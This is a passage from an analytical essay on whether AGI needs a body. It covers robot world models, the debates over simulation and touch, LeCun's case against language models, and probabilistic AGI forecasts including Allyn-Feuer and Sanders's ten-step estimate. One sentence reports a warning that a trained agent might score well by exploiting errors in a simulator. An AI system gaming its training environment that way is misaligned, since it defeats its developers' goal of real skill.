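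Other groups have also measured gains on real robots. In *WorldSample* (2026), average success on five tasks was 82 per cent with generated data, compared with 56 per cent for a method that learned only from real practice. The world model predicted the robot's behaviour badly until the researchers adapted it with data from that robot. *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports that practice with feedback from a world model raised average success on four tasks from 43.4 to 75.1 per cent.

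A robot can't usefully practise in a world model that shows the cup landing on the shelf whatever the robot does. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) compared two models under the same training budget and found that policies trained in the one that followed the robot's movements more faithfully had success rates 12 to 24 percentage points higher on real robots. With 25 attempts per task, that is three to six extra successes, so the difference on any one task could partly be luck, but policies trained in the more faithful model did better on all four tasks.

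Nvidia's GR00T 2, a model that controls robots, predicts future video and the robot's movements together, according to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), a Russian news report. Nvidia trained it on 402,730 hours of human video, 10,184 hours of recordings from handheld grippers and 23,500 hours of teleoperation. In a test of 50 tasks, it succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts with no demonstrations on the robot in question, 71 per cent with one demonstration per task and 95 per cent with five. Paired with a reasoning model that planned and checked each step, it plugged five network cables into a switch in 19 of 20 attempts. Cables are Gao's example of what physics engines get wrong, so learning from recordings may avoid that problem. Still, Nvidia used 23,500 hours of teleoperation, which is a lot by the standards of robotics, though less than a thirty-thousandth of Goldberg's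 target.

World models could also speed up research by replacing some tests on real robots, which are a major reason for slow progress according to Inference Magazine's essay. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, describes two ways to check whether tests in a world model are reliable. The Pearson correlation measures how closely success rates in the model and in reality rise and fall together. Rank violation measures how often the model puts two policies in the wrong order, and gives more weight to mistakes between policies that differ a lot in reality. A world model that overstated every success rate by 20 points would still pass both checks, so it would be useful for choosing between policies but misleading about whether any of them was ready for use.

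### Levine's objection to substitutes

Levine, of Physical Intelligence, gave the main objection to this approach when Patel asked him in an interview why robots couldn't learn in simulators as pilots do. Levine answered that a pilot uses a simulator to learn to fly a real aeroplane, knowing that passengers' lives will depend on it. A network trained on both simulated and real data isn't trained with any such goal. It learns to do well on both, as if the simulator were a game to master, and skill in the simulator may not carry over to the real world.

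He also argued that a system can't learn anything new about the real world by practicing in a world it made itself. Such practice lets it rehearse and work out what would have happened if it had acted differently, but "information about the world needs to get injected into the system". The best simulator will probably be a very good learned model, which has to get its knowledge from experience.

In his essay *Sporks of AGI*, Levine extends the objection to human video and handheld grippers. He compares such substitutes to a spork, which does the job of a spoon and a fork, but neither very well. As networks become more powerful, they get better at distinguishing the substitute from real robot data, so less of what they learn from the substitute carries over to real robots. Developers can hide the differences from the network, but that also removes information it could have used.

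Levine thinks developers should first train a model on a great deal of real data, after which it can make good use of simulation, much as language models learned from human writing before they could benefit from synthetic text. He repeated this in May 2026 in *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (Heater, 2026), and added that collecting real data is easier than many researchers assume. His company relies on collecting such data, so he has a stake in the question.

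*ARSTAG* (2026) is a good example of what he recommends. The system turns one photograph and an instruction into simulated training data. After training on this data, the policy π0.5 succeeded in 74.6 per cent of attempts on average across seven real tasks, but it had already learned from thousands of hours of real data.

The best reply is that although information has to come from the world, it may not all have to come from robots. A chess program that starts with the rules can go from beginner to champion by playing against itself, without learning anything new about the rules. The laws of mechanics are also known, and a physics engine passes on what physicists learned over centuries. Levine concedes that people have long used simulators to give robots human knowledge in this way. One reader of his essay made a similar point that tennis players can get most of their skill from drills and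 then move on to strong opponents.

In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, Vedder proposes a plan for robots modeled on the training of language models. Developers would first train a large model to imitate, then improve it by reinforcement learning in a conventional physics simulator, using virtual copies of real scenes. Companies are already trying to supply such copies. World Labs' *Real-to-sim-to-real (R2S2R) as a scalable engine for training and evaluating robot policies* (2026) presents them as a way to create the experience robots need for training and testing.

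Vedder and Levine therefore agree that imitation comes first, and they disagree mainly about how much real data it takes and how soon simulation can take over. MolmoBot suggests that simple tasks may require no data from real robots. It did have information about the real world, because it started from a model trained on ordinary pictures, video and text. Its developers also kept the part that processes images fixed, partly to stop it from adapting to the quirks of simulated pictures. Levine thinks this kind of restriction will hold back more powerful models, and MolmoBot is too simple a case to show whether he is right.

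Neither position implies a long delay. Levine's median estimate for the arrival of household robots is about 2030, and if he is wrong about simulation, developers need fewer robots than he thinks. Someone who cites his objection to simulation as a reason to expect AGI to be decades away also has to reject his view that real data is easy to collect.

### What errors in a simulator do to each claim

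Simulated practice counts as experience under the weak necessity claim but not under the physical-experience claim. Learned world models complicate this because some are trained on physical experience. Sharma and colleagues' model learned from robots, so the physical-experience claim can count those 2,000 hours, though not the practice that followed. *DreamDojo* (Gao, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot world model built from large amounts of human video. Practice inside such a model is based on what people did, so it satisfies only the weak claim.

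Under the weak claim, the effect of an error depends on what the agent is supposed to learn. If a simulator gets friction wrong by a fifth, an agent will squeeze glasses too hard or too gently, but a little real practice could correct its grip. The agent can still learn that things fall when it lets go, that a ball behind a box still exists, and that its actions cause some events. Those are the lessons general intelligence is most likely to need. Errors that make objects in a generated video sometimes vanish or pass through one another would do more damage. An agent might learn the wrong lessons about objects from them or, as Sharma and colleagues warn, find ways to score well by exploiting the mistakes.

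None of the experiments above tests this, because they all measure whether a robot completed a task. If simulators turned out to be too inaccurate to teach even the basic lessons, the weak claim would still be true. Developers would have to rely on human video or real robots, and the delay would be longer.

The physical-experience claim depends on simulators having errors. If a simulator sent a network exactly the images and motor readings that a real robot would have sent, the network would end up identical to one trained on the robot. The claim would then imply that two identical networks differ in intelligence, the same problem that copying a model raises. Defenders therefore have to argue that simulators will always leave something out, and that the missing part matters for thinking as well as for gripping. Goldberg's reasons support the first point. He writes about contact and friction,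 which make it hard to carry a glass of water, but he gives no reason to think that a mind needs to have learned about them in that much detail.

The definitional claim doesn't specify a training method, so errors matter only to the extent that they spoil physical work, such as MolmoBot's attempts to open doors.

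## Touch, hands and architectures that may have to be invented

Estimates of hours, doublings and simulated practice are based on the assumption that robots need more of a kind of experience that developers already know how to record. But in his dexterity essay, Brooks thinks the recordings leave out touch, and that without touch no quantity of them will teach a robot to use its hands. If he is right, closing Goldberg's data gap with video would not produce dexterous robots.

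### Brooks's argument from touch

The argument goes like this:

1. End-to-end learning, in which a network learns from examples with little hand-written knowledge, has transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language.
2. In all three fields, engineers first put the raw signal into a form that suited learning.
3. They knew how to do this because people already recorded speech, pictures and writing for other people to understand.
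4. Nobody has a comparable way to capture, store and replay touch.
5. Human dexterity depends on a rich sense of touch.
6. So robots that learn from video of hands will not become dexterous.

For speech, engineers cut the signal into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds and split each frame into frequency bands. For images, they arrange the camera's numbers in a grid. The networks that took over image labelling in 2012 apply the same pattern detectors across the whole grid, so a cat in the corner counts as much as one in the middle. Kunihiko Fukushima based that design on studies of the visual cortex in cats and monkeys. For English text, a small program breaks the input into pieces from a standard set of roughly 50,000, and GPT-3 turns each piece into 12,288 numbers.

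For the fifth premise, Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 receptors for light touch in the hairless skin of the hand, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some touch neurons respond to gentle indentation, others to the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, and others to stretching of the skin. Sensors in the muscles and tendons add information about muscle length and force.

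His most vivid evidence comes from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University, where a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long. This shows how heavily a person who learned with touch relies on it. But she does light the match, even though she has had no chance to practise with numb fingertips. A robot that had never had touch might learn a different method.

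The second premise supports the conclusion less well than it seems to, because three successes with prepared inputs don't prove that learning fails without them. Software can also do much of the preparation itself. In the text example, it finds the 50,000 pieces by counting common strings of letters, and further training sets the numbers that represent them. Many newer image networks have dropped Fukushima's design and learn from plain patches of the picture. A network might learn a good description of touch in the same way, if somebody recorded enough touch data.

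Brooks also thinks that developers are teaching robots the wrong thing. They train policies that map current sensor readings directly to the next movement. He suspects that people instead follow a plan and use touch to adjust how they carry it out, as when someone feels for keys in a bag. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) said he was confident for the next ten years that companies were collecting the wrong data and teaching the wrong thing. He was less sure of a third argument, that learning might not be the right approach at all.

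In the same review he predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though he allowed that it might improve markedly. This would be hard to prove wrong, since robot hands could improve a great deal and still look pathetic beside human ones.

Brooks's claim is narrower than the title of his essay, *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, suggests. When a reader proposed that infrared, ultrasound or pressure sensors might make up for missing touch, Brooks answered that he was arguing against learning from ordinary cameras alone, not against such solutions. He says cameras alone are the plan at Tesla and Figure. If that plan fails, companies can add sensors, and his argument doesn't establish how long that would take.

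Both sides have money at stake. Brooks's company, Robust.AI, builds wheeled warehouse robots, and he complains that investors ask why it bothers making them when humanoids will soon take over. Elon Musk told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that Tesla would sell its Optimus humanoid to the public by the end of 2027, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt robot vacuum maker iRobot*.

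### What touch adds to a robot

Engineers can already measure much of what a hand feels. *TacVLA* (2026) lists sensors for pressure, forces at right angles to a surface and along it, the shape of the surface, and the first signs of slipping. Most recent work adds these signals to a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

Adding touch helps with tasks that involve a lot of contact. The system in *Learning to Feel the Future* (2025) predicts what its touch sensors will register if it makes a planned movement, then uses the prediction to choose the final movement. It succeeded up to 95 per cent of the time on four tasks and beat rival systems, including some that also used touch. *ForeTac-VLA* (2026), which also predicts touch, reports an average of 95 per cent on four real tasks and strong results when the robot's view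 was poor. *UniTacVLA* (2026) found gains in adjusting, wiping, inserting and assembling. These systems do more than react to the latest sensor reading, though they still don't follow a plan in Brooks's sense.

*Feeling the Unexpected* (2026) calls models that rely on cameras "tactile-blind", because a hand can block the view and a picture may not show how slippery something is. Its system gives touch more or less influence depending on the phase of the task. On average across five tasks, the system performed 34.6 per cent better than the methods it was compared with.

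These results support Brooks on the value of touch but suggest that his fourth premise is too strong. The best example is *SimpleTouch* (2026), which used a network already trained to turn touch signals into a compact description. The researchers connected this network, unchanged, to a robot model and gave the robot 50 demonstrations of each task. The robot succeeded 77.5 per cent of the time on six benchmark tasks, compared with 66.7 per cent for the better of two rivals, and 71.3 per cent of the time on four real-world tasks. The network does for touch roughly what frequency bands do for speech, so the prepared input that Brooks says is missing may already exist in a crude form.

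These systems are still a long way from a human hand. Researchers tested each one on a handful of tasks, and they chose tasks in which contact matters, which favours touch. Touch recordings are also harder to pool than video because sensors differ. Some sensors take high-resolution images of the contact, while *TacVLA* uses a small grid of touch points.

Recording touch from people is even harder, because cameras can't capture it. Brooks praises a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. The operator wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres from their own. The robot hand copies the operator's fingers and its sensors record what it touches, while the operator feels some of the force at the joints. Each person recording needs a robot hand, so the method can't become as cheap as a phone on a head strap.

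### How far robots get without touch

Robots have also made progress with little or no touch. Physical Intelligence has demonstrated most of Holson's fifteen tasks with robots that use ordinary cameras. Any eight-year-old can do these tasks, which include hanging up a shirt with one sleeve inside out and cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. Since then, models trained mainly on recordings of people have unscrewed bottle caps (EgoScale) and folded boxes (GEN-1).

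Holson guessed in 2025 that robots trained on demonstrations were accurate to between one and three centimetres. Nvidia's robot almost always managed to plug in a network cable, which takes far more precision than that.

None of this matches human dexterity. Brooks has listed things that no humanoid company had shown by January 2026, including picking up objects the robot can't see and handling several small objects in one hand. Those tasks would test his argument better than laundry does, because cameras help least with them. But they are a small part of manual work, and many jobs don't need a human hand. Brooks reports that suction grippers have become much better at picking items from jumbled piles, while hands with jointed fingers have improved very slowly. A soft suction cup bends to fit the object, so it needs little control, and he thinks developers might be able to train a robot to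 use one with images alone.

Goldberg expects data to be enough eventually. Even his own company's sorting machines, which combine learning with conventional engineering, drop a package a few times an hour and need a person's help. He and Brooks both expect a long wait, but Goldberg thinks every hour that robots record shortens it, while Brooks thinks more recording won't help until somebody changes what the robots record.

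### From hands to general intelligence

Brooks's dates are for manual work, so they directly affect a forecast of AGI only under the definitional claim, and only if the definition requires human-level hands. The Metaculus question about the model Ferrari does not require them. A single demonstration would satisfy it, whereas Brooks's "more than ten years" is for the first profitable humanoid.

Under the physical-experience claim, the dates matter only if an AI needs skilled hands or touch to think well. The dexterity essay doesn't argue for this, and one of its readers supplied a case against it. Kim Stenger was born without a sense of touch, lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's and would not be enough for factory work or nursing. That is a fair answer about robots, but her case suggests that a person can develop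 general intelligence without ever having a sense of touch. It is better evidence than Hawking's because she has lacked touch since birth. It doesn't show that a mind can do without a body, since Stenger has always been able to move and act on things.

If touch turned out to be essential to thought, that would undermine the weak necessity claim most. Video contains no touch, and physics engines are least accurate where surfaces meet, so both cheap substitutes for robot work would lack the essential part.

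### LeCun's case against language models

Like Brooks, Yann LeCun doubts present methods, but he objects to the design of the whole system. LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta to build world models at his startup AMI (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). In a lecture in Paris on 16 September 2026, he said that LLMs are not a viable path to systems with human-like intelligence (Alliancy, 2026, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*).

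His reasoning is roughly this:

1. An LLM learns to predict the next piece of a text.
2. Text contains little of what people know about the physical world, which they learn from their senses.
3. So making LLMs larger will not produce human-level intelligence.
4. A system has to learn a model of the world that lets it anticipate what will happen.

For the last step, LeCun proposes the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network that predicts every pixel of a video uses most of its capacity on unpredictable details, such as the exact pattern of steam above a kettle. JEPA instead turns its input into a compact internal description and predicts the description of what is missing or comes next. For the kettle, the description might record that the water is boiling and will soon spill over.

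He supports the second step by comparing amounts of data, as reported in the Vietnamese news article *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*. A typical LLM trains on about 20 trillion tokens, the pieces into which software divides text. At three bytes each, that is 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the eyes send the brain about two megabytes a second. The article puts the total at nearly 100 terabytes, although the figures multiply to about 115. Xataka's Spanish article *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun* gives his token figure as 30 trillion, or 90 terabytes. So the child has received somewhere between a quarter more data than the LLM and twice as much.

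This comparison is a weak argument for needing more data from the world. Children born blind receive almost none of those terabytes and still grow up generally intelligent. And 16,000 hours is very little by robotics standards. Dyna's million hours of first-person video equal the waking hours of about sixty children up to age four. If sensory data were all that LLMs lacked, developers would already have enough of it. The comparison is a much stronger argument that children learn by a better method, and LeCun needs that point to show that a new architecture is necessary.

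LeCun's view is closest to the weak necessity claim. JEPA can learn from video, and his argument doesn't require a robot to have recorded it. People who cite him to show that AGI needs a physical body are therefore claiming more than his argument supports.

#### His critics and his dates

LeCun's best-known opponent is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has written of AI amounting to a country of geniuses in a data centre. LeCun calls this complete nonsense. He thinks an LLM has an enormous memory and can retrieve what it has stored, but can't invent solutions to new problems. Chen and colleagues, the *Nature* commentators, by contrast, think LLMs already have general intelligence.

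Some evidence from robotics also counts against him. The coding agents in ENPIRE improved a robot's skills by devising methods, testing them on real machines and keeping what worked. That looks like more than retrieval, although the agents may have been recombining published methods.

The term "language model" is also becoming harder to define. Nvidia's GR00T 2 predicts future video along with its own movements, and some of the touch systems above include a model of what contact will feel like. Companies can add a world model to a language model without waiting for a replacement. If LeCun is right that AGI needs a world model but wrong that this requires replacing language models, AGI might include his ideas and still arrive when the people he disagrees with expect it.

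LeCun's own dates are not especially late. In January 2025 he told the World Economic Forum that the current LLM approach would probably last another three to five years, so a better one would replace it between 2028 and 2030. The new approach would need further years of development to reach human level, but this is still much sooner than "decades away" suggests. Brooks expects that by 2036 there will be several candidates to replace today's artificial neurons and the ways they are connected and trained, but no clear winner. He has a more radical change in mind than LeCun, whose JEPA is built from the same kind of neurons as an LLM.

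The architecture argument is also only partly about bodies. If LLMs can't plan or understand causes without a new architecture, then AI that does office work needs one too. Waiting for that invention would push back both dates, the one for everything else that AGI needs (A) and the one for the embodied ingredient (B). AGI would then be late, but the need for a body might add nothing to the delay.

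### Dating an invention

Forecasting when a shortage of data will end is relatively easy. A forecaster can measure how much data exists, guess how much is needed, track how fast the supply grows and revise the estimate every year. Inventions are harder to forecast because nobody knows how many ideas are missing, and a field can look stuck until shortly before it succeeds. Brooks notes that people declared neural networks dead many times. He adds that once an idea works in the laboratory, major improvements often arrive every six months or so, which makes the earlier pace a poor guide to the later one.

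The missing idea may also exist already without anyone recognising its importance. In January 2018, Brooks predicted that the next big thing in AI after deep learning would appear between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published papers on it. He now counts LLMs as that thing, and their key paper, which introduced the transformer, came out in June 2017. He admits he had no idea it would be LLMs and was lucky with the date.

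The example shows that a person can sometimes predict when an invention will arrive without knowing what it will be. It also shows that the time an invention takes depends heavily on where the count begins. The transformer went from publication to worldwide fame in under six years, far less than the ten to twenty that Brooks allows for a new idea to reach a solid demonstration. Counted from the first model of a neuron in 1943, the same success took about eighty years. LeCun proposed JEPA in 2022, so Brooks's range would put a solid demonstration between 2032 and 2042.

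Forecasters who want a number often start from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance that something will happen when it has never happened before. Tom Davidson adapted the rule to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The original rule gives an even chance of success on the first attempt, which is far too high for the first year of an ambitious research project. Davidson let the forecaster choose that first-year chance instead. If it is p, and n years have passed without success, then:

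chance of success within the next m years = m / (n + 1/p + m − 1)

The chance in any year falls as failures accumulate, because each failure is evidence that the problem is hard. Davidson's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was about 8 per cent, with a range of 1 to 18 per cent.

The same formula gives a rough forecast for human-level robot hands. Brooks traces the research to Heinrich Ernst, whose 1961 MIT thesis described a computer-controlled arm and hand that stacked blocks. Someone who thinks only deep-learning attempts are relevant might start counting in 2012 instead.

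| Start of the clock | First-year chance | Chance by 2036 | Chance by 2050 | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 1 in 2 (Laplace's original rule) | 13% | 27% | 2092 |
| 1961 | 1 in 100 | 6% | 13% | 2190 |
| 2012 | 1 in 2 | 40% | 62% | 2041 |
| 2012 | 1 in 100 | 8% | 18% | 2139 |

The even-odds dates are about 150 years apart, and none of the inputs is obviously wrong. The dates for closing Goldberg's data gap from a million hours were only about 15 years apart.

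The formula also treats every year as equally productive, which is doubtful when investment in humanoids has more than doubled in a year. A forecaster can count units of research effort instead of years. If developers put as much effort into robot hands over the next ten years as everyone has since 1961, the chance of success in that time is nearly one half, unless the forecaster initially gave each unit of effort a very low chance of success.

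A base rate like this suits someone who knows only that people have tried and failed for a long time. It leaves out everything researchers have learned about the problem, including the results on touch. It also treats dexterity as all-or-nothing, whereas robots are gaining it one task at a time. The formula fits a new architecture better, since one might work suddenly, but people agree even less about when those attempts began.

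## Weighing the necessity claims in a probabilistic forecast

Davidson's formula gives the chance of a single uncertain event. People forecasting AGI are usually unsure both whether it needs a body and how long it would take if it did. They can make a separate forecast for each possible answer to the first question, then average the forecasts, giving more weight to the answers they find more plausible. Statisticians call the result a mixture. It takes three steps:

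1. List hypotheses about whether AGI needs a body, so that exactly one of them is true, and give each a weight, w, equal to the probability that it is true. The weights add up to 1.
2. For each hypothesis, estimate the chance that AGI arrives by a given year, supposing that the hypothesis is true.
3. Multiply each chance by its weight and add the results.

As a formula:

P(AGI by year t) = w₁ × P₁(t) + w₂ × P₂(t) + w₃ × P₃(t) + w₄ × P₄(t)

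The hypotheses in a mixture must not overlap. The physical-experience claim implies the weak claim, so "the weak claim" here has to mean that a system must learn from action but that simulated or human action is enough. The case where the strong claim and the physical-experience claim are both true belongs under whichever implies the longer delay.

The definitional claim gets no weight because it is about what "AGI" means, which forecasters have to decide before they start. The example below uses a definition that excludes physical work, and all its numbers are invented.

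| Hypothesis | Chance of AGI by 2032 if it is true | First forecaster's weight | Contribution | Second forecaster's weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI needs no body and no experience of action | 50% | 0.70 | 35.0 points | 0.20 | 10.0 points |
| Weak necessity claim | 40% | 0.20 | 8.0 points | 0.30 | 12.0 points |
| Physical-experience claim | 15% | 0.08 | 1.2 points | 0.30 | 4.5 points |
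| Strong necessity claim | 2% | 0.02 | 0.04 points | 0.20 | 0.4 points |
| Total | | 1 | 44% | 1 | 27% |

The second forecaster thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AGI needs a body in some sense, but still gives AGI more than a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2032. Most of that probability comes from the two hypotheses under which developers don't need robots.

The contributions also show which disagreements affect the forecast most. Moving ten points of weight from "no body" to the weak claim lowers the forecast by only 1 point, compared with 3.5 points for the physical-experience claim and 4.8 for the strong claim.

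The chances in the second column come from the later-of-two-dates formula. Suppose everything else AGI needs has a 50 per cent chance of being ready by 2032, the embodied ingredient has an independent 30 per cent chance, and joining the parts takes negligible time. The chance of having both by 2032 is then 0.5 × 0.3, or 15 per cent. The other rows imply an 80 per cent chance that simulators and video will be good enough by then, and a 4 per cent chance that developers will have built the right kind of body.

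The two dates probably aren't independent. Large investments in AI speed up both chatbots and robots, and capable AI helps roboticists. If the embodied ingredient were ready only in futures where everything else was ready too, the chance would be 30 per cent instead of 15.

### What a small weight on the strong claim does

To find a median, a forecaster needs a probability for every year. The simplest assumption is that, under each hypothesis, AGI has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. Starting from the end of 2026, the chances in the example are then about 11 per cent a year if AGI needs no body, and about a third of 1 per cent a year under the strong claim. The table shows the first forecaster's results with the strong claim included, and with it removed and its 2 per cent shared among the other hypotheses in proportion to their weights.

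| | Without the strong claim | With the strong claim at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2032 | 45.1% | 44.2% |
| Median | late 2033 | early 2034 |
| Year in which the chance reaches 95% | 2063 | 2071 |
| Chance of no AGI by the end of 2100 | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| Average wait from the end of 2026 | 11.6 years | 17.3 years |

The median moves by about two and a half months, while the date at which AGI becomes 95 per cent likely moves by eight years. A hypothesis with a weight of 2 per cent can't change the chance of AGI by any given year by more than two percentage points. Around 2034 the forecast probability rises by nearly five points a year, so a one-point change shifts the date by a few months. In the 2060s it rises by only about a quarter of a point a year on average, so a similar change shifts the date by several years. The average wait moves a lot because the strong claim,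 in this example, implies an average wait of about 300 years. Someone who reports an average date can therefore seem far more pessimistic than someone with nearly the same beliefs who reports a median.

A forecaster who divides all the weight between "no body" and the strong claim must give the strong claim 48 per cent to put the median 20 years away, at the end of 2046. If the physical-experience claim replaces the strong claim, it needs 83 per cent. The second forecaster, who spreads the weight widely, puts the median in 2042 and gives a 20 per cent chance of no AGI by the end of the century.

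### Multiplying the steps instead

A forecaster who is certain that AGI requires robots can multiply probabilities instead of averaging them. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the best-known forecast of this kind. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, which published Davidson's report.

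The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI", set the cost limit at $25 an hour, and require the systems to be in use on a large scale. They list ten steps and estimate the chance that each succeeds in time, given that the earlier ones have.

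| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 85% |
| They find a way for AGIs to learn faster than people | 40% | not applied |
| Running the equivalent of one person costs under $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Companies invent cheap, good robots and make them in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% | 99% |
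| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| AI does not cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% | 95% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depressions do not derail progress | 95% | 98% |
| Product | 0.4% | 41% |

The robot step contributes little to the 0.4 per cent estimate, though people who think AGI needs a body might cite that figure in support. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers who think robots are unnecessary to set that step to 100 per cent, which raises the result only to about 0.7 per cent. The second step is also partly about physical experience, because they expect AGIs to learn many skills slowly, from real-world feedback. Setting both steps to 100 per cent gives 1.7 per cent. Doing so for the cost of computing alone gives 2.5 per cent, more than for any other single step.

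They also don't claim that intelligence needs a body. They imagine a human-level AGI that exists only in the cloud and costs $25 an hour, and argue that it might have only a limited effect on the economy, because about 90 per cent of workers earn less than that and much of their work is physical. Conversational AIs as intelligent as people but too expensive for most jobs would not count as transformative AGI. The 0.4 per cent is therefore a forecast about the automation of work, and its robot step is the one closest to the definitional claim.

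#### How they arrive at 60 per cent for robots

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that robots would have to do about 800 billion hours of work a year and that each would last about 20,000 hours, so the world would need to make 40 million robots a year. For comparison, long-haul trucks last about 12,000 hours and computer-controlled milling machines about 30,000. If $10 of the $25 an hour pays for the body, each robot can cost up to $200,000. They guess that Boston Dynamics' humanoid, Atlas, would cost about that much, while Tesla has suggested $20,000 for Optimus. They worry more about making enough robots than about the price, because Tesla took 13 years from launching its first car to making a million cars in a year.

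The target still looks distant but not absurd. AgiBot shipped 9,700 robots in the first half of 2026. At that annual rate, one company would need about eleven doublings to reach 40 million a year, or one every year and a half until 2043, and other companies make robots too. The robots' abilities are a bigger doubt. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the robot jobs already in commercial use, such as warehouse picking and delivery, are simple ones where purpose-built machines work well. Harder tasks are not yet reliable enough for widespread use. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that AGI, which they take as given from earlier steps in their forecast, will solve such problems, so their 60 per cent is mainly an estimate of whether manufacturing can grow enough.

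### The dispute over the ten steps

In an online discussion of the paper, one critic disputed the step that requires AGIs to learn faster than people. The critic pointed out that people learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years, and the forecast covers twenty. Adults learn to operate unfamiliar machines in tens of hours. Developers can also run tens of thousands of copies of an AI at once and pool what they learn. Even if 10,000 copies learned only ten times as fast as one, that would be fast enough.

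Sanders agreed that the step would be no obstacle if AGI already existed. But if developers found the algorithms in 2038, they would have only about four years to train the systems to do nearly every job. He also thought that learning from the consequences of one's own actions in the real world has to happen in sequence. Companies had spent billions of dollars on test fleets, yet driverless cars were still learning more slowly than teenagers. The critic answered that the cars had lacked algorithms that learn as people do, which the second step assumes developers already have.

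The critic is right about the cars, because systems without human-like learning are poor evidence about systems that have it. Sanders's point about the calendar is better, but it means the first two steps are a single question about when the algorithms arrive, and a 60 per cent chance followed by a 40 per cent chance is a clumsy way to answer it.

The critic's other main objection was that automated research would shorten the later steps. People learn to do research in about twenty years. An AI working ten times as fast could learn in two years, even if it gained nothing from running many copies. It could then speed up work on chips, software and robots. So even if physical tasks were extremely hard to automate, AI could become good at research first and then help automate them.

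Sanders replied that a shortage of brains isn't holding research back. Millions of clever people don't work on AI, and companies could hire them but choose not to. Human-level AI at human cost would therefore change little, and once labour became cheap, computing power would be the limit. The paper adds that steam engines made it cheaper to mine coal for steam engines, and computers helped engineers design better chips, but neither caused an explosion of growth. Sanders suggested that the biggest disagreement with the critic was over how fast AI would improve itself, and the critic agreed.

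This disagreement affects the result far more than the robot step does. If automated research raised the chances of cheap computing, cheap robots and enough chips to 90 per cent each, the product would be 6.6 per cent, about sixteen times the original figure. Project Fetch, in which Claude quickly set up a robot dog but couldn't make it fetch a ball, suggests that automated research would help a lot with some parts of the work and only a little with others.

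The critic also doubted whether the probabilities of the ten steps should be multiplied. Suppose five independent random quantities each have an even chance of being above average. The chance that all five are above average is 1 in 32, but if only their total matters, the chance that it is above average is one half. Several of the ten steps behave more like parts of a total. A war makes AGI harder to build, for example, but fast progress elsewhere could make up for it. Sanders answered that the percentages already allow for this, since they measure whether a war would delay AGI beyond 2043, not whether a war occurs.

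That answers the point about wars, but the robot step has the same problem. It sets a fixed allowance for the body, so savings on computing can't pay for a more expensive robot. If computing cost $2 an hour instead of $15, the $25 limit would leave $23 an hour for the body, and each robot could cost $460,000. A forecaster should therefore ask whether computing and the body together cost less than $25 an hour.

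### The multiple-stage fallacy

The paper is vulnerable to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's general objection to forecasts of this kind. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the objection with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at most a 50 per cent chance at each, and concluded that he had about a 2 per cent chance of winning it. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures then implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 75 per cent.

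Multiplying is not itself a mistake. The chance that A and B both happen is always the chance of A times the chance of B given A. According to Arbital, people go wrong in what they multiply:

- They use the chance of a later stage as it looks today, when they should imagine a world in which all the earlier stages have succeeded. Even people who know this rule tend to adjust too little.
- They treat a stage as necessary when there is a way round it. Trump won so many delegates that the contested convention in Silver's last stage never took place.
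- They prefer moderate percentages, so a longer list gives a smaller answer. A cautious person who puts each of ten steps at 80 per cent ends up at 11 per cent. To reach 50 per cent, the ten steps would need to average about 93 per cent each.
- A sceptic who wants a low answer has a motive to add stages.

Some outcomes require several things to happen, and a max(A, B) forecast multiplies two probabilities for that reason. Yudkowsky therefore goes too far when he calls this approach "a doomed methodology" and recommends never using it, though a long list of requirements does need a good defence.

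Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected the objection and discuss Silver's mistake themselves. They say they chose steps general enough to cover many routes to transformative AGI and adjusted for the earlier steps, for example by assuming that a world close to AGI would build chip factories much faster than we do now and run a higher risk of war. Their main check is to apply the same method to 2100, which gives 41 per cent. They conclude that the figure for 2043 is low because the time is short, not because of the method.

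The check shows that the method can give a high probability, but not that they adjusted enough in the forecast for 2043, and some of their reasoning suggests they didn't. They base the risk of depression on one such event in about 200 years of American history, but that risk would hardly be the same in a world where machines were about to take over most work. They say AGI would probably speed up progress in robotics, but their detailed estimate relies on the previous twenty years of robotics and on Tesla's targets. They don't calculate how much faster robotics would advance with millions of cheap, human-level engineers, which their first three steps would provide.

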